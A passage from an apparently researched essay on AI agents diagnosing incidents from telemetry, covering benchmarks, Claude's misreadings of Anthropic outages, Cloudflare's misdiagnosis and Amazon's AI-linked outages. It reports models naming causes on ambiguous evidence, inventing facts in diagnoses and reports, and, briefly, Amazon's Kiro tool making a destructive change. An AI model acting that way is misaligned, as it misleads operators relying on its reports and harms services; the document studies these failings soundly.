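The models found between 86.1% and 100% of the origins when given only four groups of facts: the identity of each component, its decisions, the registry and source documents, and the values that the final check compared. Removing the tools' inputs and outputs left four of the five models at least as accurate as before. Zhu and Peng suggest that extra detail about the later steps can draw a model towards those steps.

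Operators are likely to lack decision content. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells programmers not to record a model's instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. Recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also optional. Operators can turn on recording for all of this, and OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems store the content separately and keep a reference to it in the trace. The 0.5% figure therefore applies to records limited to general fields, and a fully configured system could keep much more.

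### How far the result carries beyond synthetic failures

The result partly follows from the benchmark's design, because the fault in every run is a bad decision and records without decisions were bound to be inadequate. All the main failures also come from one program and follow one pattern, a wrong label chosen early and used later. Zhu and Peng repeated the comparison on 25 failures of another kind, in which a component accepts evidence that it should first have reconciled. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the origin of 23 with full records and none without the decision content. A new batch of 216 runs showed the same pattern of results as the first, though the same generator produced both.

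Missing telemetry has a weaker effect on diagnosis when failures arise naturally. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 cases in which three AI agent systems failed at answering questions or repairing software. Experts labelled the step at which each failure became inevitable. They did not always agree at first; real failures seldom have an origin as clear as an injected one. An agent that could search the full records identified the step in 30% of cases, compared with 17% without the inputs to each component and the description of the system. Its accuracy at naming the responsible component fell less, from 66% to 54%.

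Outputs alone evidently preserve some clues to why a failure happened, but not always enough. Chen and colleagues examined 184 failures from an older benchmark that recorded only what the agents produced, and judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them. Zhu and Peng also ran their five models on 218 of the 220 natural failures. The models found the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases when the content was visible, and in none when it was blanked out.

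None of these failures is a cloud outage. A fault in a cloud service often has its own metric. For example, a container with a saturated processor produces a high processor reading, whereas a planner that picks the wrong label produces no unusual reading. The ceiling applies to both kinds of system, but the percentages may differ, and nobody seems to have run the same matched test on the records of a large online service.

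### When a model should decline to answer

Zhu and Peng also tested whether models abstain when the causes are indistinguishable, using four versions of the records for 72 of their pairs. Two versions contained enough to identify the origin. In the other two, the twins were identical, so naming any single origin was a mistake, even if the guess was right. One of these ambiguous versions was sparse, with as few facts as possible, and the other was rich, with nearly everything except the decision content, which was as much as it could include while the twins stayed identical.

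The instructions told the models to report insufficient evidence when the records did not support a unique origin. On the sparse records, no model gave a false answer under any of four prompts. (A reply in an invalid format did not count as a false answer, so this is not quite the same as abstaining every time.)

The models behaved very differently on the rich records. The table shows, in percentages, the false-answer rate, which is the share of ambiguous records where the model named an origin anyway, and the rate of needless abstention on rich records where the origin could be identified. "Elimination" is a prompt that asked the model to rule out rival origins before answering.

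| Model | False answers, basic prompt | False answers, elimination | Needless abstention, basic prompt | Needless abstention, elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4 | 13.9 | 24.3 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 38.9 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Elimination reduced false answers for three models, with almost no downside for Claude Opus 5. The downside was larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which now declined to answer a third of the rich records that it could have solved. Over all four versions of the records, the share that GPT-5.6 Sol handled correctly barely changed, from 74.7% to 75.7%, while GPT-5.5 improved from 74.1% to 86.1%. The prompt made the other two models worse, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro falling from 38.0% to 25.9% and Qwen 3.7 Max from 38.9% to 26.6%. The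 effects also depend on the sample, since elimination lowered the false-answer rate in the fresh batch for every model except Qwen.

The contrast between sparse and rich records is the most worrying part of this experiment. Neither kind helps decide between the twins, but rich records let a model correctly describe how the resolver looked up ref-2, how the update tool changed order B, and how the final check found order A unchanged, with an entry to support each step. No entry shows who chose ref-2. That gap is obvious in sparse records but easy to miss in an otherwise complete account. Under the elimination prompt, most of the remaining false answers were later events that the records describe in detail.

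A detailed explanation with many citations can therefore mislead an operator more than a thin one. Operators can better judge an explanation by checking whether any of the cited entries would have been different if something else had caused the incident.

The models that abstained well may have responded to some superficial difference between the records rather than to the ambiguity. The rich records that identify the origin differ in several ways from those that don't.

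Models also treat uninformative measurements as evidence. Gogleva and colleagues gave seven models an experimental result and the results predicted by two rival faults. In 43 of these questions, the predictions differed by less than the measurement noise, so the result could not favour either fault. The models correctly identified the result as inconclusive only 30% to 53% of the time. Otherwise, they usually chose the fault whose prediction was numerically nearer to the result.

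*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) had already found the problem across many subjects. It tested 20 models on questions with no known answer, missing details or false premises. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training models to reason made them 24% worse on average. Those models are now old, and the results of Claude Opus 5 suggest that some newer ones do better. But false-answer rates ranged from 12.5% to 100% among models that companies were using in 2026, so an operator would have to test the particular model before relying on it to abstain.

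### Telecom faults with the decisive command blocked

Missing evidence can also make a diagnosis harder but not impossible. *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) contains 126 fault-finding tasks based on real maintenance cases in telecom networks. An agent types commands to routers, switches and firewalls, and a program replays responses recorded from the real devices. In 19 of the tasks, the command that would show the fault directly is unavailable, so the agent must infer the cause from indirect observations.

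The indirect evidence was enough for a specialist to distinguish these 19 faults from other possible causes. Yan and colleagues accepted each task only after independent experts had solved it without seeing the answer. The agents then retried the same 19 tasks with the direct evidence restored, and the table shows how many they solved.

| Agent and model | Direct evidence hidden | Direct evidence restored |
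|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 7 | 14 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 14 |
| Hermes Agent with Qwen 3.7 Max | 7 | 10 |
| Hermes Agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 9 |

Three of the four agents did much worse when they had to infer the fault without direct evidence. Each agent tried each task only once, so a difference of three tasks could be chance, but Codex solved twice as many tasks with the direct evidence as without it. When that evidence was hidden, most of Codex's failures were reasoning errors brought on by the missing data.

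Claude Code's result is harder to interpret. It solved 14 of the 19 tasks either way, but only 30 of the 107 where direct evidence was available from the start. On the 19 hidden tasks it ran about 8 commands each, against 38 for Codex. In all 44 of its correct diagnoses, it skipped at least one of the checks that the experts had marked as necessary, and overall it carried out only 28% of them. It may be good at inferring this kind of fault, but the collection also contains a few very common faults, so an agent could sometimes be right by naming a likely one. Yan and colleagues measured which commands the agents ran, and this cannot show how the agents reached their answers.

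Five human experts who had not taken part in the review solved 102 of the 126 tasks (81%), needing 40 to 60 minutes for each. Codex, the best of the four agents, solved 48%.

When an agent tried a command that had no recorded answer, the program replied "permission denied", which doesn't show whether the device was healthy. In other situations, missing data is informative. *Cloud-OpsBench* reviewed agents' investigations and found that they sometimes treated an absent container or a failed component's lack of logs as no evidence, although it was a sign that the component was not running. To tell these situations apart, an agent has to know whether a healthy component would have produced the record and whether the agent had permission to read it.

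### Attacks whose records do not join up

Missing telemetry also hampers security investigators when they reconstruct an attack. In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker hides malicious code in a package that other programmers install. Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, re-enacted seven such attacks, modelled on real incidents, and collected about 590,000 events from the affected machines and networks. They then tried to identify three or four broad steps of each attack, such as installing the package, downloading further code, connecting to the attacker and stealing data.

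The best single source of telemetry for each attack revealed 39.1% of the steps, and all the sources together revealed 48.1%. The choice of sources mattered more than the number. For the three attacks where the best pair of sources was also reported, the best single source revealed 5 of the 11 steps, the best pair revealed 7, and adding all the remaining sources revealed no more.

Tan and colleagues sort the failures into three classes:

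- A missing phase is a step that left nothing in the sources they collected. An operator would need a new source.
- An attribution break is a step that left a record which they could not connect to the others, such as a network connection with no sign of which program opened it. Here a shared identifier would help more than additional logs.
- Ambiguity arises when a record fits the attack and ordinary activity equally well, like a download that could be a routine update.

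In the payment incident, unlogged collector pauses would be a missing phase, and a request count that includes retries would be ambiguous. Log messages about slow payments would be an attribution break if they had no identifier linking them to a trace.

But evidence that seems to be missing may be in the logs and overlooked by the tool. Tan and colleagues searched the raw logs by hand for the 14 downloads, connections and data thefts that their method had failed to find. They found ten, which the matching rules had missed. The other four, all possible data thefts, were ambiguous because the logs contained signs of a transfer but did not establish that anything had been stolen. The 48.1% therefore understates what the logs contained, and an operator who responded to it by buying more telemetry might be solving the wrong problem.

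Some evidence was actually missing. In a more detailed count of 47 attack steps, 37 left a recognisable trace. Of the other ten, nine ran entirely in memory under the attacker's remote control, and encryption hid the last one. Every installation and connection to the attacker was visible, but most of what the attacker did afterwards on the machine was not.

### When sampling removes the explanation

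In a test they describe as preliminary, Tan and colleagues also examined what happens when an operator keeps only some of the events. They retained each event at random with a fixed probability, from 100% down to 10%, and repeated each setting five times. Reconstructions that used several sources deteriorated more slowly than those that used one. For example, if each event has a 25% chance of being kept, a step that leaves one event in one log has a 25% chance of leaving any evidence. If the step leaves one event in each of three logs, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. The surviving event only helps if an investigator can still connect it to the rest.

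Random loss is also less harmful than some of the sampling that operators use. *Gleaner* (2026), which proposes a new sampling method, points out that a system that favours slow or failed requests can throw away a fast, apparently successful one whose log contains the critical error. *UniSage* (2025) describes a different loss. The sampler keeps the trace of a slow request, which shows where the delay arose, but a separate filter discards the log messages about frequent garbage collection that would explain it.

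In the payment incident, that would leave a detailed trace of a slow payment and no record of the collector pauses. An agent could describe the delay step by step but could not tell whether a full memory or a slow processor caused it. Most of the models in *TelemetrySuffBench* gave false answers on rich but ambiguous records like these. *Gleaner* and *UniSage* address this by considering traces and logs together before anything is discarded.

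### Getting the missing evidence, or giving a broader answer

An agent that cannot tell two causes apart can sometimes run an experiment to separate them. The simulated gene networks of Gogleva and colleagues show how often this would help, because every fault and every permitted experiment could be simulated. In 14 of the 60 networks, only the true fault fitted the initial symptoms. In the other 46, at least one other fault fitted as well. In 39 of those, at least one available experiment would have distinguished the true fault from the others. In the remaining 7, there was a rival that no available experiment could rule out.

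The agents used this opportunity poorly. In networks with a rival that an experiment could exclude, 24.1% of the experiments they chose could separate the true fault from a rival, compared with 19.2% of experiments picked at random. They ran so many experiments that 91% of the sessions included at least one informative result, but in those sessions they diagnosed only 30% of the faults correctly.

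The models seem weakest at working out what results each possible fault would produce. When Gogleva and colleagues gave them a complete record, two candidate faults and the results expected from each, they chose the correct fault 88% to 100% of the time. When the models had to work out the expected results themselves, their accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. It may therefore help to have an agent write down the result it expects under each possible cause before it requests another measurement, because the measurement isn't worth taking if the expected results are the same.

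Experiments on a live payment service are riskier than experiments on a simulated gene network, and they require write access. They also cannot recover a log that the system didn't write during an outage. The operator can only add the missing logging in time for the next incident, and even then some causes will remain impossible to distinguish. *Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation* (2020) examines the sensors that could be added to a battery cell. Additional sensors separate most of the faults, including an internal short circuit, but they still cannot distinguish an external short circuit from a fault in the sensor that measures the load current.

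Engineers can also give a broader answer. The *Thermal Fault Detection and Localization Framework for Large Format Batteries* deals with batteries that have too few sensors to locate every fault. It groups faults by zone and places the sensors so that they can identify the faulty zone. An RCA agent could do the same with the payment service. If the records cannot show whether the cache or the leaky library is responsible, the agent can still correctly say that something in the new release is using up the memory, which is enough to justify a rollback. *TelemetrySuffBench* cannot reward such an answer because it requires a model to either name one origin or abstain.

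## Convincing explanations that were wrong at Anthropic and Cloudflare

Investigators sometimes do not check an available measurement that would distinguish between two possible causes, because they already have a convincing explanation. An AI system did this repeatedly at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Experienced engineers did something similar at Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors.

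### What Claude did well in Anthropic's outages

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a March 2026 talk at QCon London, Alex Palcuie described using Claude to investigate outages of Claude. He is one of the engineers who keep the service running, and since January he had been turning to Claude before his own dashboards. He still said no when people asked whether Claude could handle incidents alone. In an interview for QCon London (2026), he said it sometimes finds a problem faster than an engineer can and sometimes feels like "an overconfident junior".

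Palcuie's best example comes from New Year's Eve 2025, when requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began failing with internal errors. He opened Claude Code, which had notes on the path a request takes through Anthropic's systems and on the company's main data tables. Within seconds, Claude traced the errors to an unhandled exception in the image-processing code. That code had been live for weeks without trouble, so Claude looked at the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts had started sending such requests at roughly the same time.

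Claude then checked when those accounts had signed up. They belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 that shared an email template and a provider and had signed up at nine a minute. The other 3,800 had sat unused since 28 December. Claude concluded this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have passed the errors on as an ordinary bug and not called the team that deals with account abuse.

Any of these queries could have produced evidence against fraud, for example by showing that the 200 accounts had signed up in different years. But the exception was still a bug, and an honest customer with 22 images would presumably have triggered it too, so the incident had at least two causes that someone could act on.

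In another incident, a colleague who had been on the team for two or three months gave Claude Code the logs from crashing servers. Claude found the file and line number of the crash before Palcuie finished reading two pages of the same logs.

### A lost cache that looked like a rush of users

Claude did much worse with a kind of outage that Anthropic often has. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and uses them to relate later tokens to that one. These lists don't change afterwards, so the server saves them in a key-value cache. In a phase called prefill, the server processes the whole prompt in one pass and fills the cache. It then generates the answer one token at a time, reading the cache instead of reprocessing earlier tokens.

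Suppose, with made-up numbers, that users send 1,000 prompts a second, each 10,000 tokens long. If 9,000 tokens of each prompt are in the cache from earlier in the conversation, the servers have to prefill 1 million tokens a second. If the cache disappears, they have to prefill 10 million, with no additional users. The servers fall behind and requests begin to fail.

In Palcuie's graph of such an incident, prefill requests roughly double when the errors appear, and then both drop together. (The published transcript has "filter requests", almost certainly a mishearing.) Whenever he asked Claude about a graph like this, it answered that request volume had increased and that Anthropic was short of capacity and should add servers. He corrected this answer six or seven times. Writing the lesson into Claude's standing instructions helped with this outage, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation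 with causation in situations that nobody has written down.

Requests and errors can rise together because extra requests overload the servers, because failed requests make programs retry, or because a lost cache increases both. The graph looks much the same in each case. Claude picked the first explanation and treated the graph as proof. Kim and colleagues found this kind of invented interpretation in most of their runs.

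Adding servers could reduce the errors by providing more machines to handle the extra prefill, which would seem to confirm the capacity explanation. But the new machines would start with empty caches, and whatever destroyed the old cache could do so again. Palcuie would instead investigate the cache and try to salvage it.

The table compares what each explanation predicts.

| Observation | More users arrived | The cache was lost |
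|---|---|---|
| Errors | Rise | Rise |
| Prefill requests | Rise | Rise |
| Number of different users | Rises | Steady |
| Share of prompt tokens found in the cache | Steady at first | Falls at the start |

Claude based its answer on the first two rows, which cannot distinguish between the explanations. The number of different users is the best single check. Total incoming requests are less reliable because they include repeated attempts. The hit rate (the share of tokens found in the cache) is useful mainly if an engineer can see what changed first, since a real rush of users can also push older entries out of a full cache.

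Recording the cache hit rate helps distinguish a caching fault from heavier use. In July 2026, a faulty version of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to AI models, broke prompt caching for people using Claude Code through Amazon's Bedrock service. According to *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), hit rates for the customers who reported the problem fell from roughly 90% to between 25% and 45%, and their teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. The answers were still correct, so a manager who saw only the bill could easily have concluded that the engineers were using Claude more.

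Palcuie does not name the model that misread his graphs. It may not have been Claude Opus 4.5, the service that failed on New Year's Eve. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5, which gave the fewest false answers on the rich but ambiguous records in Zhu and Peng's tests. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the cache case with a newer model, so it is unclear how often Claude would make this mistake now.

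Palcuie also warns that a new member of his team would immediately believe the capacity explanation. He rejects it because he has seen this outage so many times. Engineers may stop getting that experience if Claude handles the easier incidents.

### Incident reports written by AI

The same weakness appears when Claude drafts the report after an incident. Palcuie gives it the chat channel, a transcript of the meeting and a template. It produces a readable draft and does tedious work well, such as assembling the timeline. But it tends to name one cause where he sees many contributing factors, and it has no access to unwritten history, such as why nobody tested the backup database. He urges engineers not to share a draft until a person has reviewed it, because he has seen unchecked reports spread through a company and obscure what happened.

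His team now tells Claude to insert a to-do for a human wherever it is uncertain, and a report becomes official only when someone has resolved every to-do. This seems useful, but it catches only the points Claude marks as uncertain. Claude gave the capacity explanation every time, so it might not have marked that one.

Surfing Complexity's *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (2026) supports using AI to gather material for an incident report but objects to having AI write it. A model may invent connections between systems or miss interactions that were part of the incident, and the report will still make sense to a reader who doesn't know the details. The post expects nobody to notice these errors, because nobody will have pieced the evidence together themselves. It considers this more dangerous than AI-written code, which engineers at least test.

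Some evidence suggests that such errors are common. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* found that AI summaries of security incidents left out critical details in 35% of cases and introduced factual errors in 42%. When analysts and models worked together, the summaries took less effort and were more readable.

### Cloudflare's search for an attack that was not happening

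People also follow convincing explanations that are wrong. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's network began returning error pages in place of its customers' websites. Cloudflare (2025) published a report the same day explaining why its engineers first suspected a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic.

Cloudflare's engineers had good reasons to suspect an attack. The company had recently faced a series of large attacks from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices. During the outage, the whole network recovered, failed and recovered again, which the company calls "very unusual behavior for an internal error". Then Cloudflare's status page went down, although it ran on another company's infrastructure and did not depend on Cloudflare. Some engineers thought an attacker might be targeting both. SC Media later called the attack theory "logically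 compelling".

The actual cause was a change to database permissions. Cloudflare scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot, and the scoring software reads a file listing the traits, or features, it uses. A database query generates a new version of this file every five minutes. The query did not specify a database, so after the change it also returned entries from a second one. The resulting file exceeded the software's limit of 200 features, and the program that routes customers' traffic crashed.

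Engineers were gradually applying the permissions change across a cluster of database machines. The query produced a bad file if it ran on an updated machine and a good one otherwise, so the network failed or recovered depending on which machine had produced the latest file. Once every machine had the change, every file was bad and the network stopped recovering.

Cloudflare's report calls the failure of the status page a coincidence. But in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025 post mortem* (2025), a Hacker News discussion of the report, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company didn't know the cause but suspected a big increase in load that the page's hosting couldn't handle. If he is right, people checking whether Cloudflare was down may have overwhelmed the page, and it could have failed in any outage of this size, with or without an attack.

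The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC. From 11:32 to 13:05, the team investigated high traffic and errors at Workers KV, a storage service, and tried to restore it by manipulating traffic and limiting accounts. But Workers KV was failing because it relied on the crashing program, so they were treating a symptom. By 13:37 they were confident the feature file was responsible. At 14:24 they stopped the system from producing new files, and by 14:30 they had sent a good one to the whole network. Most traffic then recovered, and the last services returned to normal at 17:06.

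It therefore took the team a little over two hours to identify the file. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, puts the search at two and a half hours and thinks it would have been much shorter if the status page had stayed up. The engineers would have needed some of that time to find the file even if they hadn't suspected an attack. When a reader asked why the fix took so long, Prince gave the suspected attack as the first reason. He added that the team then had no way to insert a good file into the distribution queue and had to restart processes on many machines.

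At 13:05, before anyone knew the cause, the engineers let Workers KV bypass the crashing program, which reduced the harm to Workers KV and the services that depend on it.

Some of the available evidence suggested that the outage was not an attack. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors networks from outside, found that connections to Cloudflare's servers were working but the servers were returning internal errors. This made an attack that clogs network links less likely, although a flood of requests can also overload servers. The crash message was more specific, since it showed that a program had hit an error it had no code to handle. Gergely estimates that a clearer log message and an alert for such errors would together have saved an hour or two.

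Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025) considers the engineers' mistake reasonable. Experienced people diagnose quickly by recognising patterns from earlier failures, which can mislead them when a new problem resembles a recent run of incidents. One outage isn't enough to tell whether people make this mistake more or less often than Claude. But the engineers gave up their explanation the same day, whereas Claude kept returning to its own until someone changed its instructions. Cloudflare says it has since completed the work that would have prevented the outage.

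### Plausible causes from almost no evidence

In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested how eight models diagnose incidents with very little information. They collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, and removed sentences that gave away the cause or the fix. GPT-4.1 then summarized what was left. The models had to name the root cause from each report's title and summary, without logs, metrics or traces.

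The researchers checked 375 of the answers by hand, covering three models on 125 incidents. Of these, 99 (26.4%) were correct, and 7 of those matched the recorded cause precisely. Among the wrong answers, 84 contained invented facts and 73 contained faulty reasoning.

The models declined to answer in only 16 cases. This is the most troubling of these figures because many of the summaries probably had too little information to identify one cause, so a careful reader would have declined far more often. The three models were GPT-4.1 and two open models with 32 billion parameters. Stronger models may be more cautious.

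In one of the incidents, customers of Google Cloud and Google Workspace could not attach files to their support cases for five and a half hours. According to the recorded cause, engineers had cut users off from the upload service by changing the configuration of the load balancer, the system that distributes requests among servers. The model's answer was that the file upload function had failed, likely because of a problem with "the backend service, API, or database". That list covers much of what can go wrong in an online service, but it doesn't include the load balancer.

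The answer still received high scores from software that compares its wording with the recorded cause. Tran and colleagues point out that recorded causes often have the form "A due to B", where A is the visible effect and B is the cause. The summary already mentions A, so a model can raise its score by repeating A even if it gets B wrong.

A count of shared words shows how this happens. The recorded cause has 23 words, and 10 of them also occur in the model's answer, including "file", "upload", "users", "due" and "to". The model's answer doesn't contain "configuration", "change", "load" or "balancer". A short, correct answer such as "a configuration change in the load balancer" would share only 7 words with the record. The short answer would do better on scores that also penalise unnecessary words, but those scores would still give "users" as much weight as "balancer".

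Across the whole benchmark, no model averaged more than 3.1 out of 100 at naming causes on BLEU-4, which measures matching runs of up to four words. On BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, averages were between about 77 and 82. GPT-4.1 scored two and a half points higher than the DeepSeek model on BERTScore for the Azure incidents. In the manual check across all five providers, GPT-4.1 had 34 correct answers and the DeepSeek model had 33. A company that chose an agent by its BERTScore could get one that describes symptoms better but is no better at finding causes.

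### Why fitting the evidence is not enough

An explanation can fit every observation its author mentions because the author chose which ones to mention. Suppose a false explanation predicts whether each of 20 metrics rose or fell, and is right about each one half the time by luck. On average, ten metrics will match it. If the report includes only those ten, the reader sees ten confirmations and no failures. If someone had picked ten metrics in advance, the chance of all ten matching would have been 1 in 1,024.

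Readers also tend to overlook gaps in a plausible explanation. According to Cloudflare's report, the feature file normally had about 60 features, doubled in size, and then exceeded a limit of 200. Doubling 60 gives only 120. Another passage in the report has "more than doubling", but the file would have had to more than triple. The diagnosis is still very likely right, because the service recovered when the team restored an old version of the file. An attack would not explain that recovery, which is much better evidence than the plausibility of the explanation.

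The strength of an observation depends on how much more probable it is under one explanation than under another. For two explanations A and B, Bayes' rule gives

odds of A over B afterwards = odds beforehand × P(observation | A) / P(observation | B).

Take A to be a lost cache at Anthropic and B a rush of users, and suppose an engineer begins by thinking the rush four times as likely. Prefill requests and errors rising together might have a probability of 0.9 under either explanation. The ratio is then 1, and the graph should not change the engineer's mind at all. A steady number of users might have a probability of 0.9 if the cache was lost and 0.05 if there was a rush. That ratio is 18, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 18 to 4 in favour of the lost cache. (These probabilities are made up, but the reasoning would be the same with others.)

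Checking the number of users is a discriminating test, one whose result should differ depending on which explanation is right. Writing down the result expected under each explanation first makes it harder to read any result as support for a favourite. At Cloudflare, an engineer could have checked whether each recovery followed a drop in traffic, as expected in an attack, or the arrival of a new feature file.

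Someone had to think of the file before making that check. The repeated recoveries seemed to indicate an attack partly because nobody had thought of an internal fault that came and went every few minutes. Bayes' rule can only compare explanations that someone has proposed. Surfing Complexity's *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* therefore recommends that incident teams include people with different perspectives, or at least someone who asks, "How do we know the problem isn't Y rather than X?"

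Surfing Complexity also argues that a single AI agent will never escape fixation on one hypothesis, so some incidents will need several agents. "Never" seems too strong, since on New Year's Eve Claude changed its explanation from a software bug to fraud without any help. Using several agents may not solve the problem either, because if they all run the same model and see the same graph, they could all ask for more servers.

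A repair can also help engineers distinguish between possible causes. If Claude identifies a recent release as a likely cause and the release is easy to roll back, Palcuie recommends doing so to see whether errors fall. The result is informative if the rollback would not have reduced errors under the other explanations. Adding servers during the cache failure would be a poor test because it could reduce errors whichever explanation was correct.

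## Engineers who followed wrong AI advice at Amazon and Meta

A wrong explanation harms a service only when someone acts on it. In two incidents in March 2026, people followed wrong advice from an AI system. As a result, an engineer at Amazon contributed to an incident on the company's shopping site, and an employee at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, exposed sensitive data to colleagues who had no permission to see it.

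According to the public record, the Meta engineer asked a technical question, and Amazon has not said what its engineer was trying to do, so neither AI is known to have been diagnosing an outage. The cases are still relevant to root-cause analysis, because an engineer has to make the same judgement about whether to trust an AI's advice when carrying out a repair it suggests.

### A bad week for Amazon's shop

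*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week. In one of them, on 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. The incident reportedly caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

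The second, on 5 March, was much larger. Shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts, and Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the trouble began around 2 p.m. Eastern time. Complaints on the tracking site Downdetector peaked at about 22,000 and had fallen below 650 by 8:16 p.m. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment".

On 10 March, the retail technology teams discussed the outages at their weekly meeting. The Financial Times reported that a document prepared for the meeting named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. The newspaper also saw a second version, from which someone had deleted that reference before the meeting. Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, adds that Amazon's internal messages described the incidents as having a "high blast radius",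 meaning each affected a lot at once.

Amazon responded with a public statement on 11 March, according to *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026). The company said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that an engineer in that incident had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and the Financial Times had already corrected some of its first claims.

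### How far the two accounts conflict

Amazon's denial contradicts the internal document less than its tone suggests. The document covered incidents since the third quarter of 2025, while the denial covers those from about a week in March. "GenAI-assisted changes" is also a broader category than AI-written code, because it includes changes an engineer types by hand after asking an AI tool what to do. The deletion of the phrase is weak evidence either way, since someone could have removed it because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

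Amazon's claim that the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept. The company blames its own systems for letting an engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. Fixing those systems is sensible, because limiting how far one change can spread also contains mistakes that have nothing to do with AI. But by Amazon's own account the engineer was following the AI tool's advice, so the advice contributed to the incident. A search for the root cause would go back further, to the wiki page that nobody had updated.

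Quinn, a longtime critic of Amazon's cloud business, thinks the statement is a poor defence because Amazon admits in it that one person with bad information could break the site. He says the company was eager to clear its AI tools but ready to blame its engineers, both here and after an outage in December 2025, when its coding tool Kiro made the destructive change itself.

Amazon has not said which incident involved the wiki. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reports that Amazon's AI assistant Q helped trigger the 2 March incident. According to the same documents, a change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process caused the 5 March outage. If Amazon is right that only one incident involved AI, the wiki was probably involved in the 2 March incident, but this is an inference from two separate accounts. That incident would then account for less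 than 2% of the orders lost on the two days.

According to the headline of Roytburg's article, the wiki advice crashed the site, but nothing in the article connects the advice to the six-hour outage. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* dates that outage to 2 March, but the Downdetector figures fit 5 March.

### Why an outdated page is harder to notice than a missing one

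Amazon has not published the wiki page, but an invented example shows how such a page can mislead. Suppose an engineer at the shop with the payment service once wrote on a wiki page that the fix for full memory was to restart every copy of the service at once. This was safe at the time because the checkout put each order in a queue, and the payment service worked through the queue when it came back. A year later, the team removed the queue to make payments faster, and nobody edited the page. When another engineer asks an AI tool about high memory use, the tool finds the page and recommends restarting every copy. The engineer does so, and all the payments in progress fail.

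The tool's search found the outdated page, so it gave a specific answer that would have been correct a year earlier. The answer agreed with an official document, so checking the citation only made it look more reliable. If nobody had written the page, the search would have found no procedure, and the tool could have reported that. It might still have made one up, but the engineer might then have noticed that the answer had no source.

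If nobody edits the page when the system changes, rereading it won't show whether the advice still holds, because the wording is the same whether or not the queue still exists.

The page's age is better evidence of whether its advice is still right. If, for example, there is a 5% chance each month that a change to the system makes such a page wrong and nobody corrects it, the chance that the page is still right is about 54% after one year (0.95^12) and about 29% after two (0.95^24). An engineer who opens the wiki can usually see when someone last edited the page, but an AI tool may pass on the advice without the date.

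An outdated page is in one respect less of a problem than missing telemetry, because an engineer can usually still inspect the system's current design. In the example, the checkout's configuration would show that the queue is gone. But the engineer may not know to check, because the page's author may have thought the queue too obvious to mention.

Amazon's word "inferred" could mean that the tool repeated bad advice from the wiki page, or that it combined an old fact from the page with other knowledge and drew its own conclusion. Correcting the page would fix the first kind of error but might not fix the second, because the tool could draw an equally bad conclusion from an up-to-date page.

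Written knowledge is among the things that help AI systems most, so companies can't avoid the risk by withholding documentation from them. But a redesign could make the rules that helped Gopal and Krishnan's agent, or Claude's notes on Anthropic's systems, wrong.

In October 2026, Amazon's engineering leaders ran into the same problem when they revised the company's description of a software engineer's job. Terkowitz (2026) writes in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that they left out detailed AI practices because any definition would probably look outdated within a year. Repair instructions have to be more specific than a job description, because an engineer in an outage needs to know exactly which service to restart and how.

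### What Amazon changed afterwards

Amazon says it has fixed the issue and updated its internal guidance. The press also reported a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect shoppers. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, wrote that the reset would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop.

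NDTV reports that the new rules require engineers to have two people review each change, record it in a documentation and approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's central reliability rules. The Indian Express adds that managers up to vice president had to audit the code changes in their organisations. For the longer term, Treadwell promised "deterministic" safeguards, which apply fixed rules, and "agentic" ones, which use AI.

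The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this, saying it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. The denial is consistent with the reset if the new rules apply to every change to a critical system, whether or not AI was involved.

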